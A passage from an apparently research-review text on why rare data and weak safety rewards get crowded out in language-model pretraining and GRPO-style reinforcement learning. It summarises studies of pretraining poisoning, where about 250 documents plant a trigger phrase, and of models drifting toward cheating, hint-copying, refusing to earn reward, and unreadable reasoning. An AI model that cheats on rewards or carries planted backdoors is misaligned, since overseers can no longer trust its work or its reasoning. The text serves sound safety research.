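When trained on 720,000 biographies, the model recalled as many facts as about 287,000 complete biographies contain, but when trained on all 1.28 million, it did no better than guessing. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites later work that also found that pruning data helps when capacity is limited.

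The other method adds short versions of the same facts. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 10% real Wikipedia biographies. They then added compact entries with only a name, date of birth and occupation, keeping the biographies and entries together at 10% of the mixture. When the compact entries had a tenth as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts as with the biographies alone. At three tenths, it learned about 20 times as many. Average scores on five general tests barely changed compared with using the biographies alone.

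The threshold also makes small models unreliable for comparing data mixtures, which developers often do before training a large model. A small model might learn nothing from a rare source that a large model would learn well, so the developer might wrongly discard the source. Going from 70 million to 7 billion parameters lowers the critical frequency by a factor of about 200 with the measured exponent, or about 370 with the predicted one.

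### Low-quality text and source labels

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much low-quality text reduces the knowledge a model stores. They also used invented biographies, both as the useful text and as the low-quality text, which described 100 million other people and made up seven eighths of the tokens. They compared models trained 100 times on each useful biography, with and without the low-quality text. Models trained on the mixture stored up to 20 times less of the useful knowledge.

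The knapsack argument doesn't explain this loss well. The models learned almost none of the facts about the other 100 million people because those facts were so rare, so they can't have taken up much capacity. Their gradients more likely added noise or partly erased the useful facts between appearances. Longer training also helped much more than in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. After 300 appearances of each useful biography, the models stored 3 times less than models that had seen each one 100 times without the extra text. After 1,000 appearances, they stored only 1.3 times less.

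When the extra biographies covered just 1,000 people and were repeated many times, they did no harm, probably because the models soon learned them and the gradients from them shrank. A large amount of unimportant text therefore does much less damage if the model can learn it quickly.

Source labels removed most of the damage. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction in stored knowledge after 100 appearances shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. After 300 appearances, the models stored as much as those that had seen each biography 100 times without the extra text. The token had no preset meaning, so the models must have learned during training that it marked text worth remembering. A developer could add the name of the website, such as wikipedia.org, to the start of each document.

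### Rare words and the choice of optimiser

A model may fail to learn something rare for reasons other than limited capacity. Kunstner and colleagues point out that word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Each rare word contributes little to the loss, but rare words together make up a large part of the text.

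As in their toy problem, gradient descent is slow on rare classes in a simple classifier where each class has its own input. They proved that the loss on a class with frequency π falls roughly as 1/(πt) with training time t. With sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the class's frequency.

"Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models" shows that the problem isn't specific to language with an experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. The experiment added about 10,000 new classes of five examples each, made by copying existing pictures and putting a small barcode in one corner. Half the data then came from the ten original classes and half from the rare ones. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. Every step used the whole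 dataset, so the cause wasn't that rare classes were missing from some batches.

The newer optimiser Muon spreads its updates more evenly over the possible directions in a weight matrix. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), it learned rare facts substantially better than Adam and common facts equally well. So part of what looks like a lack of capacity may be slow optimisation. But Adam doesn't remove the threshold in the mixing ratio, since Gu and colleagues found it in models trained with Pythia's standard settings, which include Adam.

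### When a few hundred documents are enough

The strongest evidence against a general rule that rare data gets crowded out comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone adds documents to the training data to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of documents linking an unusual phrase to meaningless text. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce meaningless text after the phrase, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

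The power law that Gu and colleagues found partly explains why the number of documents needed barely changes with model size. Souly and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so both grew by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. With an exponent of 1.283, the critical frequency falls by a factor of about 52 over that range. Because the largest model's dataset is also about 22 times larger, the number of documents needed should fall by a factor of only 2.4. With an exponent of 1.152, it should fall by a factor of 1.6.

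But Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and twice the standard amount of data. Going from half to twice cuts the documents' share to a quarter, yet the effect was about as strong. In smaller experiments with other behaviours, including some on fine-tuning, the number of examples again mattered much more than their share. These results conflict with the biography experiments, where the same number of appearances led to 87% recall at a high ratio and 0.5% at a low one.

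### Possible explanations for the difference

The number of examples may matter in some kinds of learning and their share in others. To test this for memorised text, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each text up to 256 times. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised nearly every kind of text less well in the longer run, despite the same number of repeats. The share also determines how much corrupted text harms a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the increase in a model's uncertainty about clean text roughly follows a power law in the share of corrupted data.

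The longer run put more unrelated text between repeats, and forgetting during those gaps may explain why it weakened memorisation. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of a run, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they were spread over the whole run. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on ordinary text gradually weakened a learned behaviour, though this forgetting was apparently slower.

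Another explanation is that a model can learn one simple association more easily than hundreds of thousands of separate facts. In the knapsack argument, the value of learning something is how much it reduces the loss per bit of capacity. Storing a random 10-bit fact takes about 10 bits and saves at most 10 bits of loss each time the fact appears, a ratio of at most about 1. If storing the link between a phrase and a style of text takes 50 bits and saves 2 bits on each of the next 500 tokens, the ratio is 20, so the link is worth learning even if it appears much less often than the fact.

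The evidence for this explanation is only indirect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a more complex behaviour almost never appeared when the relevant documents made up 0.01% of the data or less. This suggests that a few hundred documents may not be enough for every behaviour, but the experiment also differed from the earlier one in ways other than complexity. A proper test would vary the number of associations while keeping the frequency of each fixed. Documents meant to make a model honest probably fall between the two extremes, since they teach a few general habits but have to cover many situations.

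The two kinds of experiment may also differ in how much the rest of the data interferes. An unusual phrase hardly appears elsewhere in the training data, so few other examples push the model toward a different response to it. But many facts share their wording with more common ones. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) studies cases where a rare fact and a popular one share most of their context, and the model gives the popular answer to both. The error rate rises with the logarithm of their relative popularity, so making the popular fact 100 times as common as the rare one, instead of 10 times, adds as many errors as going from 100 to 1,000 times. This supports the idea that competition over a shared context matters, but it doesn't show whether 250 documents were enough because the phrase was unusual.

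Related data can also make a rare signal easier to learn. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird's name and received a name no longer in use. Afterwards, only about 8% of the model's answers to Michael's questions on other subjects sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names raised the figure to 72%, while answers to other users rarely changed.

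Clarke and colleagues relate this to gradient starvation. Without the added examples, the request for a bird's name predicts the old-fashioned answers as well as the name Michael does, so training does little to teach the model about Michael. Once the modern bird names are added, the request alone no longer predicts old-fashioned answers. In a similar experiment, general instruction data did not have this effect when it replaced all the contrasting examples. The effect also required a minimum number of examples of the rare signal, and it weakened when so much contrasting data was added that the average batch contained less than one rare example. These results come from fine-tuning, and Clarke and colleagues did not test whether contrasting examples have the same effect in pretraining.

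## Weak rewards inside a combined reinforcement-learning signal

In pretraining, a model gets an error signal from every token of a rare document, but in reinforcement learning it learns only from its own answers and, in GRPO, only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A safety reward can therefore have little effect even if developers apply it to every answer. Violations may be so rare that the reward hardly varies, a larger reward may determine how the combined reward is normalized and leave the safety reward little weight, or safety prompts may produce smaller gradients than other tasks.

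### Rare violations

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in one of every 1,000 answers, and GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt. The chance that a group contains no violation is 0.999⁸, or 99.2%, and such a group provides no training signal about violations. Nearly all the other groups contain exactly one violation. If GRPO computes advantages from the safety reward alone, the violating answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, and each of the seven safe answers gets about +0.4.

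More generally, if a share p of the answers to a prompt are safe, a group of G answers contains both kinds with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* that the safety signal falls to zero when the answers in a group are all safe or all unsafe. When nearly every answer is safe, there is little left to learn, although a model that breaks the rule in 0.1% of its answers would still break it 1,000 times a day if it gave a million answers. Losing the signal is worse when every answer is unsafe, because GRPO treats a group of eight unsafe answers exactly like a group of eight safe ones.

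When Chen and colleagues trained models on harmful prompts, half the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. In those groups, only the regularisers act on the model. One penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour, and the other, an entropy bonus, encourages variety. If the model can reach only unsafe answers, they spread its probability more evenly among those answers. At equal strength, they would move two kinds of unsafe answer from 80% and 20% to 67% and 33%. On difficult prompts, unsafe answers did become more varied during training but remained common.

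Plain GRPO still helped some models. Chen and colleagues averaged the error rates on three tests of harmful answers and one of unnecessary refusals. The average fell from 43.7% to 24.7% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but rose from 22.6% to 24.9% in Qwen3-4B. Their method, which adds supervised training on safe reference answers and changes the rewards and regularisers, lowered the average to 16.3% in the DeepSeek model and 1.7% in Qwen3-4B.

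Larger groups would catch more violations, but sampling is only part of the problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on the expected gradient, which averages over every answer the model could give:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγ · σ^(2/3).

Here V is the expected reward for a prompt, L is the length of the answer, γ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's outputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. When the reward barely varies, the gradient almost vanishes, even if the expected reward is far from its maximum.

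In the simplest case, a single adjustable score sets the probability p of a violation, and the gradient is p(1 − p). The gradient is 250 times smaller when one answer in 1,000 is a violation (0.001) than when half are (0.25). GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but this offsets little of the difference. With groups of eight answers, the expected gradient is still about 175 times smaller.

Razin and colleagues separated this effect from poor sampling by using classifiers with so few labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first taught each network several random labels per example, then rewarded just one label. If that label wasn't among the earlier ones, the network started with nearly all its probability on equally wrong labels. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the same examples succeeded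 quickly.

The same pattern appeared in small language models. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a test reward of 0.12, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and entropy bonuses did not help. After fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts for 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning.

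Adam didn't solve the problem in these experiments, because prompts with more varied rewards determined how it scaled the gradients for the whole batch. If a developer trained only on prompts whose rewards barely vary, Adam could enlarge their small gradients. A reward that is already weak because it is rare may therefore have even less effect in joint training.

### A shared scale for large and small rewards

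Developers often add several rewards together before GRPO computes the advantages. Suppose an answer earns 1 point if it is correct and 0.1 if it is safe. Each happens half the time, independently of the other. The standard deviation of the total is

√(0.25 + 0.1² × 0.25) ≈ 0.50.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so being correct raises an answer's advantage by about 2 and being safe raises it by about 0.2. Once every answer in a group is correct, only the safety reward varies. The standard deviation then falls to 0.05, so being safe raises the advantage by 0.1/0.05 = 2.

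| Answer | Advantage in a mixed group | Advantage when all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | +1.09 | +1 |
| Correct but unsafe | +0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong but safe | −0.90 | – |
| Wrong and unsafe | −1.09 | – |

In the mixed group, training encourages a correct but unsafe answer almost as much as a correct and safe one. When all the answers are correct, it strongly discourages the unsafe one. At 50% accuracy, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all correct or all wrong, while at 99% accuracy about 92% are all correct. The same safety reward is therefore weakened early in training, when most groups are mixed, and amplified late, when most are all correct. Lowering its weight to 0.01 would reduce the difference in training signal between safe and unsafe correct answers to 0.02 in the mixed group, but the difference would still be 2 in the all-correct group.

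In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) give a general formula. If reward k has weight λₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and the total has standard deviation σ, its effective weight is

λₖσₖ / σ.

In the example, the effective weight is 0.1 in mixed groups and 1 when every answer is correct. It is lower still when unsafe answers are rare. If only 1% of answers are unsafe, σₖ is about 0.1 and the effective weight in mixed groups is about 0.02.

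Amplification can also happen early in training, when a task is so hard that every answer in a group fails. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a task and much smaller rewards for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the prediction rewards could dominate the advantages. With prediction-reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. They had learned to stay where observations were easy to predict. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, agents succeeded as often as those trained without the prediction reward.

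*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin et al., 2026) describes a similar risk with rewards for accuracy and speed. If every answer in a group is wrong, speed alone determines the advantages, so the method discards groups without a correct answer. A safety reward could cause the same problem if the model can earn it by refusing. On a task the model always fails, refusing would be the easiest way to earn a higher reward than the rest of the group.

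*TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. In the example, being safe would then be worth about 0.2 even in all-correct groups, as long as correctness still varied elsewhere in the batch. This prevents the late amplification but leaves the safety reward weak. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that very small denominators amplify noise in the gradient, which is another reason to avoid them.

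### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from the chip company NVIDIA, propose normalising each reward within the group before adding the results:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.

A final step subtracts the batch average of A and divides by the batch standard deviation, so the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this step, with weights of 1 and 0.1, A is 0.2 higher for safe responses than for unsafe ones in both kinds of group. Equal weights would make the difference 2. But if every response in the batch is correct, the final step still enlarges a difference of 0.2 to 2.

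GDPO also preserves information that can be lost when rewards are added before being normalised. Suppose one of two answers satisfies both rewards and the other satisfies neither. GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the better answer had satisfied only one reward, whereas GDPO makes the gap between their advantages twice as large. But GDPO can lose information too. In another of the paper's examples, two answers satisfy only the first reward and a third satisfies only the second. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so all three answers get zero advantage, although the paper states that their advantages are non-zero.

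In the experiments, GDPO usually beat GRPO by a few percentage points. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. When GRPO skipped the division by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format. That division had ruined Wang's household agents, but this model seems to have needed it, possibly because dividing amplifies whichever small reward still varies, and the format reward was useful.

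On mathematics, the rewards were for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on AIME, a difficult competition, but exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of answers. After training with GRPO, it scored 50.2% and exceeded the limit in 2.1% of answers. With GDPO, it scored 53.1% and exceeded the limit in 0.2%. Under both methods, the model lost some accuracy while learning the easier reward, which was for length.

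Changing the weights did little to prevent this. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's AIME score to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. Liu and colleagues also report that training sometimes failed to converge without the final batch normalisation.

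### Later tests of GDPO

Some later work supports separate normalisation. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) found that it beat plain GRPO when training models to describe images, using rewards for accuracy, completeness and style. Hu and colleagues found that it reduced near-ties between answers and made training steadier.

Other tests exposed a weakness. If seven of eight answers meet a length limit, the eighth gets −2.6 on length. If it is also the only correct answer, it gets +2.6 on correctness, and with equal weights the two cancel. A nearly satisfied reward can thus hold back a much harder one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measured the effect on four mathematics tests with a 7-billion-parameter model:

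| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO, the method the paper proposes, multiplies a reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how close the reward's batch average is to its maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suits a length reward but could be dangerous for a safety reward. With γ at 0.75, as in this experiment, the multiplier is about 0.006 when 99.9% of answers are safe, so the method would nearly switch off the safety reward while violations still occurred. *DVAO* (2026) gives less weight to rewards that vary little within a group, which would similarly weaken a safety reward when violations are rare.

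Girgis and colleagues instead raise the weight on a rule while the model breaks it too often and lower it once the model complies. They trained a model to plan routes for self-driving cars, with rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction, and a fourth reward for progress, comfort and similar goals. Before reinforcement learning, the car stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of the real test scenes.

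| Weights | Rewards added first | Rewards normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Adjusted during training | 88.7% | 92.8% |

With fixed weights, the car made more progress along its route but left the drivable area more often, even though three of the four equally weighted rewards concerned safe driving. Normalising the rewards separately helped a little, and adjusting their weights helped much more. The researchers also tried a stricter reward that fell to zero whenever the car broke a safety rule. Training with this reward reached only 80.0%, probably because an unsafe plan received no reward, however good it was otherwise.

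The two changes also worked best together on the GSM8K word problems. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, Girgis and colleagues measured 76.8% accuracy with GDPO, 73.1% with adjusted weights on summed rewards, and 88.7% with adjusted weights on separately normalised rewards. GDPO's answers were half as long as the best method's, which suggests that the reward for brevity had again outweighed the reward for correctness.

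The practical guide *What Broke & Why* reports four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline with a single combined reward. It attributes this to dilution of the correctness signal and recommends giving smaller rewards only for correct answers. One run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these results are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

Putting rewards on equal scales doesn't guarantee that safety has enough influence. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on AI caregivers for people with dementia, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as only one of five rewards. If an unsafe answer scores −1 on safety and +1 on each of the other four, its equally weighted total is +3, and training encourages it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and doesn't stop their gradients from conflicting.

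### Tasks with unequal gradients

Even when rewards are on the same scale, some tasks can have much larger gradients than others. An answer's contribution to the update is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, and GRPO normalises only the advantage.

Wu and colleagues studied imbalanced gradients by training three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on two sets of tasks. The first set combined programming, a number puzzle, mathematics and questions about financial documents. Despite equal sampling, programming had squared gradients up to 15 times as large as those for mathematics, but one of the smallest improvements in reward. The second set contained the three mathematical tasks, including the simple arithmetic that produced the 33-fold difference.

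To test whether large gradients were still a useful guide for choosing tasks, the researchers sampled tasks more often when their gradients were larger. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it dropped from 62.0% to 60.5% on the first set and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the second. The differences for the smaller models were two points or less, so the experiment shows no benefit from this sampling but doesn't establish that it is consistently harmful.

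Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the imbalance by the size of the advantages, the average reward or the length of prompts and answers. Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but advantages of the same size could produce very different gradients in different tasks.

None of these tasks concerned safety, so the results don't show whether safety prompts would have larger or smaller gradients than the rest. The experiments also didn't compare joint training with training on each task alone, so they show that some tasks' gradients dominated but not how much this crowded out the other tasks.

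Several 2026 papers propose corrections. For tasks with long documents, *GoLongRL* divides each task's advantages by the typical spread of its rewards among responses to the same prompt. This corrects for differences in reward spread but probably can't remove every imbalance, since Wu and colleagues found large ones even with normalised advantages. For programming tasks, *ASTOR* estimates each task's usefulness during training and adjusts the task's share of the batch and its regularisation accordingly. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* resolves gradient conflicts separately in each part of the network.

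*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports that tasks differ in how many of their groups have identical rewards, and that those with fewer such groups dominate the update, even when developers give weaker tasks more weight. Tasks that test for rare violations therefore have less influence, because most of their groups have identical rewards. Suppose 10% of prompts test for violations that occur in one of every 1,000 answers, and half the groups from other tasks have mixed rewards. With groups of eight and a separate reward for each task, safety prompts supply only about 0.2% of the groups that teach the model anything, so a developer who looked only at the share of prompts would overestimate the share of useful safety training by a factor of more than 50. The paper's method adjusts task weights according to each task's reward and recent improvement.

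## Behaviours that the reward does not distinguish

Developers can't reward every habit they would like a model to keep. A reward for passing a programming test, for example, is the same whether the model solved the general problem or wrote code that handles only the cases in the test. Suppose a model starts reinforcement learning with a safe way and an unsafe way of completing its tasks, and both earn full reward. In the simplest mathematical model of reinforcement learning, training still changes how often the model uses each one.

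### Why the more common behaviour gains ground

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved this for a model that chooses from a fixed set of behaviours. Each behaviour i has an adjustable score ηᵢ, and the model chooses it with probability

πᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / (e^(η₁) + … + e^(ηₙ)).

Training follows the policy gradient, which changes the scores in the direction that raises the average reward R̄ fastest. If behaviour i earns an average reward of rᵢ, its score changes at the rate

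dηᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − R̄).

The term in brackets is the behaviour's advantage. The factor πᵢ is there because the model learns about a behaviour only when it tries it. Two behaviours with the same reward r always have the same advantage, but the model tries the more common one more often. The ratio of their probabilities therefore changes as follows:

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(r − R̄).

If behaviour 1 starts out more common and r is the highest reward available, the right-hand side is positive as long as the model still sometimes does something that earns less than r. The ratio therefore grows throughout training, even though both behaviours earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues call this amplification. They also show that every behaviour that earns less than the highest reward eventually disappears.

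The effect can be large. Suppose a model completes 10% of its tasks at the start, and success earns 1 and failure 0 however the model succeeds. Solving the equations gives the share of successes that are safe at later points in training:

| Tasks completed | Safe share, starting at 60% | Safe share, starting at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 51% |
| 50% | 69% | 52% |
| 90% | 82% | 54% |
| 99% | 92% | 59% |

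The same figures apply if the unsafe behaviour starts ahead. A safe behaviour that accounts for 40% of the successes at the start accounts for only 8% by the time the model completes 99% of its tasks. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast this happens but not which behaviour gains share.

But amplification depends on how the model is built. If each behaviour's log-probability rose in proportion to its advantage, without the extra factor πᵢ, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded behaviours would stay constant. A language model has no separate score for each behaviour, so it isn't clear how closely it follows either rule.

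Chance can also affect which of two equally rewarded behaviours a model learns. In July 2026 the alignment research group Geodesic published simulations of the same kind of model, with updates based on small samples of attempts, as in real training. Even when the two behaviours started with the same probability, one often took over because the model happened to try it more in the first few steps. Two training runs from the same starting point could therefore produce different behaviours. The outcomes varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

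### How this differs from gradient starvation

In gradient starvation, the model would learn a feature from the training signal if another feature hadn't already removed the error. Here the task reward contains no information about safety at any point, so there is no weak signal to crowd out, and training on the reward alone wouldn't teach the safe habit.

Starvation sets in as the error approaches zero, while amplification happens only as long as the model still has something to learn. A starved feature stays weak, but amplification can make a safe habit rare even if it was common before training. Rescaling gradients can help when one task dominates another, but it does nothing against amplification because there is no safety gradient to rescale.

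Adding a small safety reward favours the safe behaviour, but at first the reward may be too small to stop the unsafe behaviour from increasing faster. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed safely, 6% succeed unsafely and 90% fail. Successes earn 1, and safe ones earn a bonus of 0.1. The score of the safe behaviour then rises at a rate of 0.04 × (1.1 − 0.104) = 0.040, while that of the unsafe behaviour rises faster, at 0.06 × (1 − 0.104) = 0.054, despite its lower reward. The bonus would have to exceed about 0.44 to prevent this at the start of training. As failures become rare, a smaller bonus is enough to reverse the trend, but training may end before that happens.

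### When cheating earns more than honest work

In Geodesic's second example, cheating earns a higher reward than honest work. A model can complete a task honestly, cheat or fail. It can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, but cheating always works, so the average reward is 0.8 for honest work and 1.0 for cheating.

Training leads to cheating if honest work and cheating start out equally common, but the model first learns to work honestly if cheating starts out rare. For example, suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8, cheating earns 1 and failure earns 0. When 10% of attempts are honest, 1% are cheating and the rest fail, the average reward is 0.09. The score for each behaviour rises at a rate equal to its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The score for honest work therefore rises at 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071, about eight times as fast as the score for cheating,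 which rises at 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.0091.

This advantage doesn't last. Once failures have disappeared and the model works honestly 99% of the time, its average reward is 0.802. Honest work now earns slightly less than that, so training begins to discourage it while still encouraging cheating. With enough training, the model always ends up cheating.

The rarer cheating was, the longer this takes. Once failures are gone, cheating with a 0.1% share takes about nine times as long to catch up with honest work as cheating with a 1% share. Making cheating rare before reinforcement learning therefore delays it but doesn't prevent it, though the delay may be enough in a run of limited length. The delay is less reliable when updates come from small samples. Some starting points that led to honest work in Geodesic's exact calculation led to cheating in some sampled runs, because the model happened to cheat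 early.

### Behaviour on tasks outside training

A reward can also fail to distinguish two behaviours because they differ only on tasks outside training. In Geodesic's third example, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one mostly fails in other situations. Three runs that started with different proportions of the two had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that started with mostly aligned thinking did well outside training.

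Barzdukas and colleagues created a similar situation in a real language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 short transcripts to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are the same. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

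They then used reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although no training example had punished correct answers on label B. When they trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and its accuracy on label A collapsed. The same pattern appeared in several other models, and when the two characters differed in the language they reasoned in rather than in name.

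In a larger version with six labels, the researchers built a model that refused on whichever three labels they left out of training. In another version, which used dates, training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks still did not improve performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would not improve its performance on later ones.

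These experiments show that reinforcement learning can change behaviour on tasks it never scores, by selecting a policy that the model uses on both scored and unscored tasks. A safe behaviour could disappear in the same way if it happened to belong to a policy that earned less reward. The experiments provide little evidence about how often unscored behaviour changes this way naturally, since the researchers deliberately taught the model two policies with opposite strengths. They also don't test amplification, because Alice and Bob earned very different rewards on the training questions.

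### The Price equation and hitchhiking traits

Most habits are somewhat more or less common among answers that earn a high reward, rather than perfectly neutral or tied to a named character. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses an equation that George Price developed in 1970 for evolutionary biology to describe how such habits change.

A trait is any property that one can score in a prompt and its answer, such as flattery or the use of a particular phrase. Let s be the score of one prompt and answer, and T the average score over everything the model produces. Let ω be the probability of that prompt and answer after a training step, divided by its probability before. The change in the average is then

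ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The covariance, or selection term, is positive when the answers that training makes more likely tend to have more of the trait. The second term, transmission, is the average change in the trait score of the same answer, weighted by ω. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, because training may change how the model represents the same answer.

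Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if selection changes it even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. In one condition, the questions had no hints. In the others, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and separate runs used hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

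Suppose hints are right 75% of the time, and an untrained model follows the hint in 40 of 100 answers and otherwise guesses among the other three options. Of the 40 answers that follow the hint, 30 are correct, compared with 5 of the other 60. If one update makes every correct answer 13% more likely and every wrong answer 7% less likely, the share that follows the hint rises to 30 × 1.13 + 10 × 0.93, or 43.2%. The covariance between following the hint and the relative change in an answer's probability is 0.032, which matches the increase of 3.2 percentage points. If hints are right only 25% of the time, following them works no better than guessing, and the covariance is zero.

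To measure the habit, the researchers gave each trained model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They checked how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained with less accurate hints or none.

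The reward depended only on correctness, but it still encouraged copying because the hint was usually right during training. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the model had copied it or calculated it. This pressure to copy is stronger than amplification, because it can spread a habit that starts out rare.

Once the model has a habit of copying the hint, GRPO may have trouble removing it. If all eight answers to a question copy the hint, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Starvation could have a similar effect, since copying a hint that is right 90% of the time leaves little error to learn arithmetic from. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

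The Price equation's estimate of the final change in hint-following was within 0.033 of the actual change in every condition. A close match is expected, because the equation is true by definition. It needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it can only account for a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't forecast a training run. The match mainly shows that one can estimate the covariance accurately from a sample of answers.

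Their second experiment is more useful for prediction. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on the GSM8K word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activations, which they found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components. They froze the layers where they measured the features, so transmission was zero. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, though accuracy kept improving after that. A developer might therefore get some warning by checking which unwanted traits correlate with high reward before training starts, but the correlation may change during training.

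The obvious way to stop a harmful trait from spreading is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward, which Soubki and colleagues suggest but didn't test. Such a penalty may also lower task performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines whether a model's written reasoning stays in normal, readable language, which task rewards usually don't measure. Koller proved that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the answer, places no limit on how strange the language can become, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In experiments, the language drifted when models learned new kinds of reasoning that their developers couldn't have drawn out of the original model. Koller also proved that limiting the drift means limiting the expected reward. If that holds in practice, developers who want readable reasoning on the hardest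 tasks will have to accept somewhat lower performance.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

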